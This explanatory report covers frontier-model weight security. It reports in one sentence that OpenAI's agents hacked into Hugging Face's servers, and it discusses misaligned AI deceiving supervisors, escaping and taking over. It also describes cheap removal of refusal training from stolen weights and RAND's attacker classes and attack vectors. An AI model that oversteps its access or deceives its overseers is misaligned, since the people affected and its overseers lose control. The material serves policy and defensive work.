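# Preventing the early theft and misuse of frontier AI models

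## What model weights are and why a stolen copy matters

Frontier models are AI models that are at or near the highest capability at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build them, and most sell access over the internet while keeping the model on computers they control. Someone could still copy the model and run it elsewhere, or a customer could use their access to cause harm. Both worries have grown as the models have become more capable. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

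### Training and running a model

Today's large models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how much the output of one unit affects the next. During training, the developer feeds the network examples of text, images or other data, and an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This happens over billions or trillions of examples. The main phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a shorter second phase, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work and trains it to refuse certain requests.

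Running a finished model, called inference, is much simpler. The computer loads the weights and converts the user's request into numbers. It passes these through the model's layers to produce a short piece of text, then repeats the process for the next piece. The weights do not change during inference. The calculation does not depend on who owns the computer, so a copy of the weights on another machine will do what the original does.

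### A file that someone can copy

A finished model's weights are stored in one or more files, like any other data. Their total size is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes used for each. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Real models come out close to this estimate. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for anyone to download, has one trillion weights and needs 1.09 terabytes of disk space, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2*, a guide to running the model at home. The number of bytes per weight varies because developers can store the numbers at different levels of precision. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly published models, has 375 billion weights and fills 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the published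 description of a newer model, lists 2.8 trillion weights at four bits (half a byte) each, and the chip maker AMD puts that file at about 1.56 terabytes. A file of this size is easy to carry, but RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied the protection of weights in detail, counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The design of a network, by contrast, is compact enough for an engineer to memorise.

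Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the developer's service keeps working and the developer may not notice the theft. Recovering a stolen copy achieves little if the thief has made others.

Producing the weights is very expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the research behind such a system costs far more than the training run that produces the final weights. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Spending has risen steeply since then. Epoch AI, the research organisation that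 published the estimate, cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that figure covers more than training.

A thief pays for none of this, and RAND names only two things that someone with stolen weights still needs. One is enough computing power to run the model, and the other is the network's design, which they might be able to work out from the weights. Running a single copy takes modest computing power by the industry's standards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 Nvidia H200 chips as the smallest installation for Kimi K2 in a standard configuration, and AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight of its own chips. Serving many users or running many copies at once takes much more computing power.

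Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, but not the training code, the results of failed experiments or the staff who could build the next model. The thief also does not get the surrounding software that lets the model search the web, operate a computer or carry out long tasks, although a competent team could rebuild much of it. These gaps would matter a good deal to a company or government that wants to stay at the frontier, but they may not matter to a thief who wants one dangerous capability now.

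### Why safeguards do not travel with the copy

Most of the safeguards that developers use to limit what customers can get from a model are separate from the weights. Filters block some requests and answers, monitoring systems look for signs of harmful use, and account checks help the company learn about its customers and shut out those who break the rules. These all run on systems that the developer controls, between the customer and the model, so someone who runs a copy on their own computers can leave them out. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because the models run on a closed system that the company oversees.

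Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights themselves, so it does travel with a copy. But whoever holds the weights can train them further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers reversed safety training cheaply, in one case for less than $200 of computing on a model with 70 billion weights. Hobbyists also do this routinely. CBS News found that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 results for "abliterated", the usual word for a model from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. These examples come from published models, many of them far smaller than frontier models, and a larger model would cost more to retrain. But the method depends on access to the weights, which a thief has, so it would be unwise to count on refusals surviving a theft.

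The most promising way to build a model that stays safe in anyone's hands is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability it would teach. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They also note that OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in its gpt-oss models, whose weights it published, and reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Removing data probably works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to modify a pathogen, than for a skill like finding flaws in software, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A developer that wants its own model to do advanced biology or security research for trusted customers also has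 a reason to leave the ability in.

When a company discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can correct the version it runs for all customers at once, but it cannot correct a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief does not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

### Four ways to get hold of a capability

Outsiders can gain a frontier model's abilities without stealing its weights. They can misuse an ordinary account, train their own model on the frontier model's answers (distillation), or wait for a developer to publish the weights of a model with similar abilities (an open-weight model) and download them.

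| Route | What the actor ends up holding | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | A complete copy, with all the model's abilities | No |
| Misusing an account | The answers already received, and access for as long as the account lasts | Access, yes; answers, no |
| Distilling | A separate model with some of the original's abilities | No, though the developer can cut off the supply of further answers |
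| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete copy of a model that its developer chose to publish | No |

The developer has more control over account misuse than over the other routes, but it can ban a customer only after the misuse has occurred. If the harmful part of a project needs only a few good answers, the customer may get them before anyone notices, and may return under another name. Anthropic conceded in the documents for its 2026 stock market listing that people may get around its filters and monitoring, and that its checks on customers vary by sales channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

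Distillation uses the same accounts to collect a model's responses and train another model on them. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Whoever trains the new model keeps it even after losing access to the original, and can remove its refusals or publish it. The new model is usually an imperfect substitute, and training it takes money and skill that a small group may not have.

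Downloading an open-weight model is free and not in itself illegal. Websites that host these models can delete a dangerous one, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and pass it on. This lack of control also helps people with good intentions. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the company used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack, according to CBS News. But a would-be attacker has to wait for a developer to publish a model that is good enough. Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, as still behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

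Stealing weights is therefore the only route that provides all of the newest abilities, with no safeguards and no way to recall the copy. It is also by far the hardest of the four. Someone who can get what they need from an account or a download has little reason to attempt it, and protecting weights will not stop that person.

### The early period

How much a theft matters depends on when it happens. The "early period" runs from when a dangerous capability first exists in one developer's model until it becomes widely available. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported that in April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too risky to release to the public, the first it had publicly described that way. An early period had begun for any of the model's dangerous abilities that no other developer could match.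 A model is worth stealing from the day it has such a capability, which may be well before the public hears of it.

The end of the early period is harder to define. A company may sell a capability to millions of customers, but if its safeguards work, the capability remains out of reach for people who would misuse it. A more useful definition is that the early period ends once people whom a careful developer would turn away can easily get the capability without stealing it. This often happens when a good enough open-weight model is released. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag between closed and open-weight models at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and the figure for other capabilities may well differ. Once a comparable open-weight model is out, a theft adds little to what anyone can download. RAND makes the same observation about single models, noting that guarding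 particular copies has no value once the weights are public.

### Who counts as a bad actor

A "bad actor" here is a person, group or state that would use a model to cause serious harm, or would run it with reckless disregard for safety, however they obtained it. Lists of security threats usually focus on the theft itself. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's listing documents mention hostile states, employees who abuse their access or come under pressure to share information, and people who might seek a job under a false identity. If an employee sells a copy and never runs it, the danger depends on the buyer.

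A criminal group that wants a model for extortion or large-scale fraud fits the definition if the harm is serious. Shutting down a hospital's computers for ransom qualifies, but writing a few convincing scam emails probably does not. A new capability is most valuable to such a group in the early period, because victims have not yet had a chance to prepare.

A rival state that steals a model only because it fears falling behind, with no plan to attack anyone, is a more difficult case. Catching up is not in itself serious harm, and a state that ran the stolen weights with care would not be a bad actor. But outsiders cannot verify a state's motives, and states seldom have only one. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets. A government that runs such operations would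 presumably use a stolen model for more than keeping pace. Even a state with peaceful intentions would create a second place from which the weights could leak, perhaps with weaker protection than the first.

The careless company does not want to harm anyone, so only the second half of the definition covers it. Recklessness is a matter of degree. Developers differ widely in the safeguards they apply, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a company with fewer precautions than its competitors is not necessarily reckless. An accident does not prove recklessness either, so the break-in at Hugging Face does not by itself show that OpenAI was reckless. A fair test is whether a company knows its model has a dangerous capability and runs or releases it anyway without precautions it could reasonably have taken. Better security at the leading developers might have kept the capability from such a company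 if it stole or distilled its model, but not if it trained the model itself.

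## The argument that dangerous users need only be few at first

Some criminal groups, hostile governments and careless companies will probably get hold of very capable AI eventually. One hopeful view is that this need not end in disaster if only a few of them have it at first and everyone else uses the same technology to prepare. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed a detailed version of this view in a series of posts in 2022 and 2023. He wrote mainly about AI systems that pursue dangerous goals of their own, so the argument needs some changes to apply to people who steal or misuse a model.

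### Karnofsky's scenario

The fullest account is in Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). A "nearcast" is an attempt to answer strategic questions about advanced AI by assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. Karnofsky imagines a company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI (roughly, systems that could automate the work people do to advance science and technology) within a year. Magma expects it will be six months to two years before anyone else deploys something comparable. He also imagines an organisation called IAIA, a name inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that tracks advanced AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones.

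Magma first has to make sure that its own systems behave as it intends. This is the alignment problem, and a system that pursues other goals is "misaligned". Karnofsky thinks the problem could be easy or extremely hard for systems of roughly human ability, depending largely on how accurately developers reward a system during training. A system with few opportunities to score well by deceiving its supervisors may simply learn to do what they want. Fairly cheap precautions might also help, such as training some AIs to look for signs of danger in others.

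If Magma succeeds, it still faces the deployment problem. Other developers may release dangerous systems because they take less care, or because advanced AI has become cheap enough for almost anyone to build. Magma cannot solve this by stopping work, since a less careful rival could then build advanced AI first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers and governments will together have enough power to contain the incautious ones, either by preventing a dangerous deployment or by preventing the deployed system from causing a catastrophe.

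*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* divides the scenario into three phases. In Phase 1, Magma tries to build a system that is both powerful and aligned. In Phase 2, it has such a system and works with IAIA to reduce the danger from everyone else. Phase 3 begins once there is very little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI, and misuse by people becomes one of the main dangers only then. Karnofsky says little about preventing misuse before Phase 3 and describes the topic as relatively unexplored.

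### How a small lead could grow

Karnofsky thinks that an early majority of safe systems could become self-reinforcing. The owners of safe systems could use them to find and fix software flaws, leaving fewer for an equally capable dangerous system to exploit. Governments could use them to look for dangerous AI projects. Customers would also be more willing to buy systems they trusted, and the revenue would pay for research into better and safer ones. A dangerous system would have to compete for money and allies with many others just as capable.

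Standards could add to this advantage. Karnofsky describes a path in which a few leading companies first adopt a voluntary rule, for example that nobody should deploy an AI able to copy itself and survive unaided unless there is strong evidence of security and alignment. Companies that refused would find it harder to attract staff and customers. Governments would later make the rule law, hiring the people who had developed it, and powerful countries might enforce it abroad. He admits the early versions would be easy to evade, but thinks even a weak rule would make companies more careful.

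The same AI labour could also build more powerful and more dangerous systems. Karnofsky answers that safety research does not have to keep up with this work indefinitely, because a cheap alignment method or one convincing demonstration of danger might be enough to change how most developers behave. This is plausible for developers who want to avoid a catastrophe, but a demonstration of danger would not deter a group that wanted to cause one.

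In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent even if safety efforts barely grew, but he does not claim that success is likely. He listed three main objections to his view: AI might become too powerful too quickly, human-level ability might bring ambitious misaligned goals, and attackers might have such an advantage that a few dangerous systems would be enough. He thought each objection less than 50 percent likely to be right. But if each had a 40 percent chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22 percent.

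### The argument in five premises

Applied to people who steal or misuse a frontier model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cautious developers are the first to build AI with a given dangerous capability.
2. Few other people or groups steal or misuse that AI during the early period.
3. Those who do are short of means, such as computing power, money and skilled staff.
4. The well-run majority uses its lead for defence.
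5. A small minority cannot then cause irrecoverable harm, such as human extinction or a permanent takeover.

None of the premises requires perfect security. Karnofsky argues that if each attempt to steal a dangerous system took months or more, the delay could make a huge difference, because cautious developers could do so much with their own systems in that time. The premises can also partly make up for one another. For example, the world can probably tolerate more thieves if they have very little computing power or money. But nothing makes up for the first premise being false, because a reckless company or hostile state that builds the dangerous system itself doesn't need to steal one, and the cautious developers then have no lead to use.

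### Whether cautious developers get there first

Karnofsky concedes that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's leaders will be cautious when it matters, and that until AI becomes truly dangerous, any company can argue that it must move fast now to have influence later. He also has a personal interest in the question. He disclosed in 2023 that his wife was the president of Anthropic and owned significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

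Partial progress on safety can encourage a company to take more risk. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. A company will not release a very unreliable system, because an accident would hurt the company too. It can release a very reliable one with little danger to anyone. If the system falls between these extremes, the company may expect to profit from releasing it even though the risk to everyone else outweighs the benefit. A developer that has always been careful could release such a system without realizing it if it overestimated how well its safeguards work.

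The speed of progress also matters. Karnofsky expects the "takeoff" from human-level AI to much more capable AI to be explosive by historical standards, and thinks it could take only months. It could be so fast that developers have to control far more powerful systems before they have safe human-level ones to help them, but he says he has seen no reason to put the chance of that above 50 percent. He is uncertain partly because automated AI research might mainly increase the number of AIs, which would be easier to manage, or mainly make each AI more capable, which he considers more dangerous and somewhat more likely.

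A fast takeoff would make a lead more valuable but harder to use well. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if automation made AI research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a stolen model would soon be far behind the newest one. But a hospital or power company would still have only six months to replace its vulnerable software. The developer's own staff would have less time to check each new system, and a rival would gain more by skipping the checks.

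Recent experience suggests that leads are short. Karnofsky assumed that Magma would have a lead of at least six months, and Epoch AI found a lag at the bottom of that range between closed and open-weight models in cyber capabilities. The gap between one leading company and the next may be even smaller.

A long lead might not last either, because it would alarm other governments. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, even a cautious developer could lose its lead just as the lead became useful. The analogy is uncertain, since a government may find it much harder to recognise a dangerous AI project than a missile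 launch.

The first premise is therefore easier to defend for one capability at a time than for the whole AI race. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos in April 2026 fits the premise for any dangerous capability that no other developer could match at the time, but it gives little evidence about who will build the next dangerous system.

### Whether the majority would use its lead for defence

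Well-run AI systems, however numerous, protect vulnerable organisations only if someone gives them defensive work, pays for it, and persuades those organisations to act on the results. A million copies that summarise documents and answer customers do nothing to secure a water company's vulnerable computers.

Karnofsky doubts that ordinary commercial incentives are enough for this. A company will normally pay for security that protects its own business, but that may be much less than it needs to resist a determined state. Guest and colleagues similarly argue that because AI companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, governments and charities can add most by funding safety research that reduces large-scale risks. The fourth premise probably depends on these funders as much as on the developers.

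Some defence does pay for itself. Software companies want to find flaws in their products, and banks want to detect fraud. Pandemic preparation is harder to sell, because its benefits are spread across everyone and it may never be needed. The premise is therefore more convincing for commercial software than for biology.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the 2026 break-in. If trusted defenders cannot fully use the best models, the majority is smaller in practice than it looks.

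### From misaligned AIs to malicious people

Karnofsky mostly has in mind a minority made up of AIs with goals that nobody intended. Parts of his argument do not apply to malicious people with obedient AIs.

A cheap and reliable method of alignment would make misaligned AIs rarer, because even a selfish developer wants a product that does as it is told. But it would not reduce the number of people who want to cause harm, and it would give them AIs that are more useful and less likely to cause accidents that hurt their owners. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem, where the principal is the person or organisation that the AI is aligned with.

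Whether alignment helps or hurts here depends on who controls the weights. Better alignment makes an attack harder for a customer, because the developer has trained the model to refuse to help. But someone who steals the weights can cheaply retrain the model to obey them, and the developer's progress in making its models follow instructions then helps the thief.

Malicious people also start with more resources. A misaligned AI that escaped from its developer would have to acquire money, computers and human helpers without attracting attention. A criminal group already has some of these, and a government has all of them. Competition from safe AIs might make it hard for an escaped AI to earn money, but it would hardly affect a state-funded intelligence agency.

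On the other hand, most people are easier to deter. Karnofsky thinks misaligned AIs are less likely to do damage if they have little chance of achieving their aims in the end. The same is true of most criminals and governments, who also have to worry about prison, sanctions or retaliation, but not of someone who simply wants to destroy. Karnofsky observes that capable people who want widespread destruction, even if it harms them too, are rare and have so far failed to cause it.

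This history is reassuring only if such people failed for reasons that AI will not change. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the cult had limited expertise, and argue that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage. A group still needs materials and practical skill, so good advice might not be enough. But if a lack of knowledge was a large part of what held such groups back, their past failures are weak evidence of what they could do with a stolen frontier model.

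Karnofsky's standard for success is also lower than most people would accept for misuse, because he is asking whether humanity can avoid losing control of the world to AI. He suggests that even after a terrible attack, a fairly small number of survivors might be enough to stop the misaligned AIs if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered the misaligned ones. That may be correct, but an attack that killed millions of people would be a catastrophe even if humanity recovered. The fifth premise could be true even if several such attacks took place. Anyone who wants to prevent them needs the stronger claim that a small minority cannot cause mass death. That claim depends on how easy attack is compared with defence, and the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes is less optimistic about this than Karnofsky.

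### Outnumbered and constrained

Bad actors can be outnumbered without being constrained, or the reverse. They are outnumbered if they run far fewer copies of capable AI than everyone else does. They are constrained if they lack the means to do what they want, however many copies other people run.

Suppose an intelligence agency in a large country steals a frontier model while the developer's customers are running millions of copies. The agency would run far fewer copies, but this would not meaningfully constrain it, because it has its own data centres, thousands of engineers and its government's protection. It could put ten thousand copies to work on a single secret weapons project.

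Suppose that a developer finishes a dangerous model and, as a precaution, gives access only to a few dozen security teams. Someone leaks the weights, and thousands of petty criminals each rent a machine to run a copy. For a few weeks, the criminals may run more copies than the defenders do. Although they are not outnumbered, each is still constrained by having only one copy, little money, and no laboratory or trained staff.

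These cases call for different responses. The defenders in the leak need wider access quickly to fix the flaws that the criminals will look for. Wider access would do little about the intelligence agency's weapons project, which other governments would have to discover and deter. How constrained someone is also depends on the task. A shortage of chips would stop a criminal who needed thousands of AI workers for months, but not one who needed a few good answers.

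### The argument for nonproliferation

Others rely less on a safe majority and focus on keeping dangerous AI from malicious people. Guest and colleagues consider two ways such people could get a powerful model that obeys them. They could train their own, though few groups could afford to, and governments could make it harder by licensing developers and controlling access to large computing clusters. They could also obtain the weights of someone else's model. Guest and colleagues expect preventing this to be more important, and suggest better security at AI companies and limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models. The public could still use those models over the internet.

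Hendrycks and colleagues argue on national security grounds that states should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states, as states have tried to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers and governments would protect model weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. Protecting weights and blocking misuse would keep the number of dangerous users low, and controlling chips would limit what the remaining ones could do.

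The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for chips than for weights. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that are difficult to make and that inspectors can count. A government may be able to recover smuggled chips, but it cannot recall copied weights, so controls on weights have to prevent the theft.

The main disagreement with Karnofsky is about the fifth premise. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders. If it favours attackers, they would restrict it when it could cause catastrophic harm, and they consider restriction debatable when the harm would stay local. They believe that attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in attacks on critical infrastructure, so for these capabilities they would want the number of dangerous users to be as close to zero as possible, not just small.

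Both sides nevertheless want strong protection for weights. If safe systems could not contain the danger, Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* would have governments clamp down on AI development and, if necessary, threaten to use powerful technologies to enforce the rules. The two views would differ most clearly after a terrorist group had stolen a model. Karnofsky would still expect the world to have a good chance, and would prioritize getting safe systems to as many defenders as possible. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the capability the group has acquired, those defenders may not be able to prevent a catastrophe, so action was needed before the theft.

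## Who would steal a model, and what has happened so far

A terrorist group, a criminal gang and an intelligence agency could all have reasons to steal a frontier model, but their chances of success differ widely. RAND has estimated those chances in some detail. The public record of actual thefts is much less detailed and may be incomplete.

### Five classes of attacker

In its 2024 study, RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. The budget is for a single operation, not the group's total spending.

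| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the company's systems |
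| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying, physical operations and similar work | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

OC1 covers hobbyists and hackers who attack many targets at random. Many professional hackers who work alone belong in OC2. OC3 includes famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations and firms that specialise in industrial espionage. Many foreign intelligence agencies can run OC4 operations, and RAND thinks the leading countries can each run more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

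The classes describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one. A low-effort attack by a skilled criminal gang counts as OC2. Even the strongest intelligence agency will make an OC5 effort against very few targets, but an AI company could well be one of them. Given what the leading developers spend, a government that wanted a comparable model might consider $1 billion a reasonable price for stealing one.

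The budgets probably understate what states can do. RAND gives the example of a tool for breaking into a computer through the Chrome browser, which someone might estimate costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a tool can reuse it for much less. RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. A company whose own government's intelligence services target domestic organisations would find theft much harder to prevent.

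RAND puts an insider, who could be one unhappy researcher, in the same class as a team of ten professional hackers. It does so because a company has to invest about the same amount to defend itself well against either, although some of the measures differ. An insider has far less money and expertise than the hackers but may already have access to sensitive systems. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Employees may act for money, out of anger or under threat, and some may have taken the job in order to steal. An intelligence agency that recruits an employee adds that person's access to its own resources.

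This ranking complicates the argument that dangerous users can be few and poorly resourced. RAND estimates that terrorists and criminals reach OC3 at best, so a company that could stop every OC3 attack would keep its weights from most of the people who might want to cause destruction for its own sake. The remaining thieves would mostly be states, which are best able to use what they steal but are also easier to deter than terrorist groups, provided that someone discovers the theft.

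### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 methods, or "attack vectors", that could help someone reach and copy a model's weights. It groups them into nine categories and scores each method's chance of success for each class of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table below gives the highest score in each category.

| Category, in plain terms | Methods | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
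|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software flaws to run programs on the company's machines | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Obtaining and misusing logins | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the system that decides who gets access | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Finding a route or a copy that the main defences miss | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking the AI software, or rebuilding a model from its answers | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
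| Intercepting signals, or reaching networks cut off from the internet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting to the machines in person, by stealth or by force | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Going through a supplier | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing, threatening or planting people | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

By the individual scores, no method gives an OC1 attacker at least a 60 percent chance of success, and only two give an OC2 attacker that chance: attacking software that the company has failed to update, and tricking its staff. The number rises to 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Some methods are realistic only for states. Getting a spy hired, for example, scores 1 for OC3 but 5 for OC5.

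These figures are the chances that a single method succeeds, not that an attacker steals a frontier model. Except for methods of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. It also counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. An attacker who needed three steps in a row, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would complete all three only about a third of the time if the steps were independent. But an attacker who fails with one method can often try another, and the company has to defend against all of them.

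RAND based the scores on expert judgement and precedent. It interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were from frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The other 18 included government security specialists, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND listed a method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, commented on draft scores, and discussed them at workshops. The published scores are a rough average. RAND disregarded any expert's claim that an attack was infeasible for a class that had already carried it out.

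That is a reasonable way to use scattered knowledge, some of it secret, but it is weaker evidence than testing which teams of different sizes could steal a model, which RAND did not do. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and people who see a draft score may not move far from it. The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, break-ins and what states can do, so the scores are least certain for the attackers who are hardest to stop.

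If the estimates are wrong, they may well be too low. RAND's researchers assume that states have methods unknown to outside experts, and note that most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before attackers could use today's AI systems.

### Leaked weights

People outside a leading developer have obtained the weights of a strong model without permission at least once. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within weeks someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked. RAND cites both leaks and considers that at least one, and perhaps both, put a leading model of its day permanently beyond its developer's control.

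The copies apparently came from people who had received them legitimately, and nobody seems to have broken into either company. This is a reason to limit the number of organisations that hold a model's weights, even if all of them are trustworthy. LLaMA was far weaker than today's frontier models, so the lack of a catastrophe after its leak is little reassurance about future leaks.

### Stolen secrets and spying

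Other thieves have taken information about how companies build their models. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He was arrested in March 2024. This is the best-established case in the public record because a court has tested the evidence, but it concerns trade secrets, not a finished model.

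Trade secrets and weights are useful to different people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen weights work immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief goes on to build. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to build them. A rival company or a government might therefore value a good training method more than any single model, while a terrorist group could do very little with the method except sell it.

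Techniques are also harder to protect, because someone can explain a valuable idea in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who consistently rated spying through people as the most important threat to this kind of knowledge. The specialists worried about employees who sell secrets and about those who reveal them by accident at conferences or parties. Some methods, including exploiting misconfigured systems and careless former employees, seemed feasible even for amateurs.

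An outsider can learn something useful without reaching the best-protected systems. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo that year about the danger of Chinese infiltration, and he shared it with some board members after the break-in.

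Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic three years later. In late October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic records of user accounts. Both descriptions could be true, but the claim about model details comes from Cathedral. No one has reported that the intruders reached the weights in either case.

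In a third case, the US Justice Department announced on 13 October 2026 the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

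No court has yet ruled on these charges. Contact with a royal who is hiring also does not show that someone acted on a government's orders. If the allegations are correct, private conversations and travel plans were at risk. That information might help someone plan a later theft but would not let them run a model. The case would still show how little equipment an insider needs. RAND's definition of OC3 allows for insiders with hardly any money because they are already in the building.

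### How much the lack of a known theft shows

Bengio and colleagues state that, as of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed. This is consistent with the LLaMA leak if a leak by someone who was allowed to hold a copy does not count as theft. The 2026 break-ins and charges described above do not add a confirmed theft, since the public accounts of them include no claim that anyone copied a frontier model.

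Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, has written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reported this on 1 October 2026 in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at the companies' model weights, and for details of their security measures against such theft. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

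None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Even if every attempt had failed, it would help to know how many there were, how close the attackers came, and how long each company took to notice. A company that had caught dozens of intruders early would be in a better position than one that had caught none, because the second might be failing to detect them.

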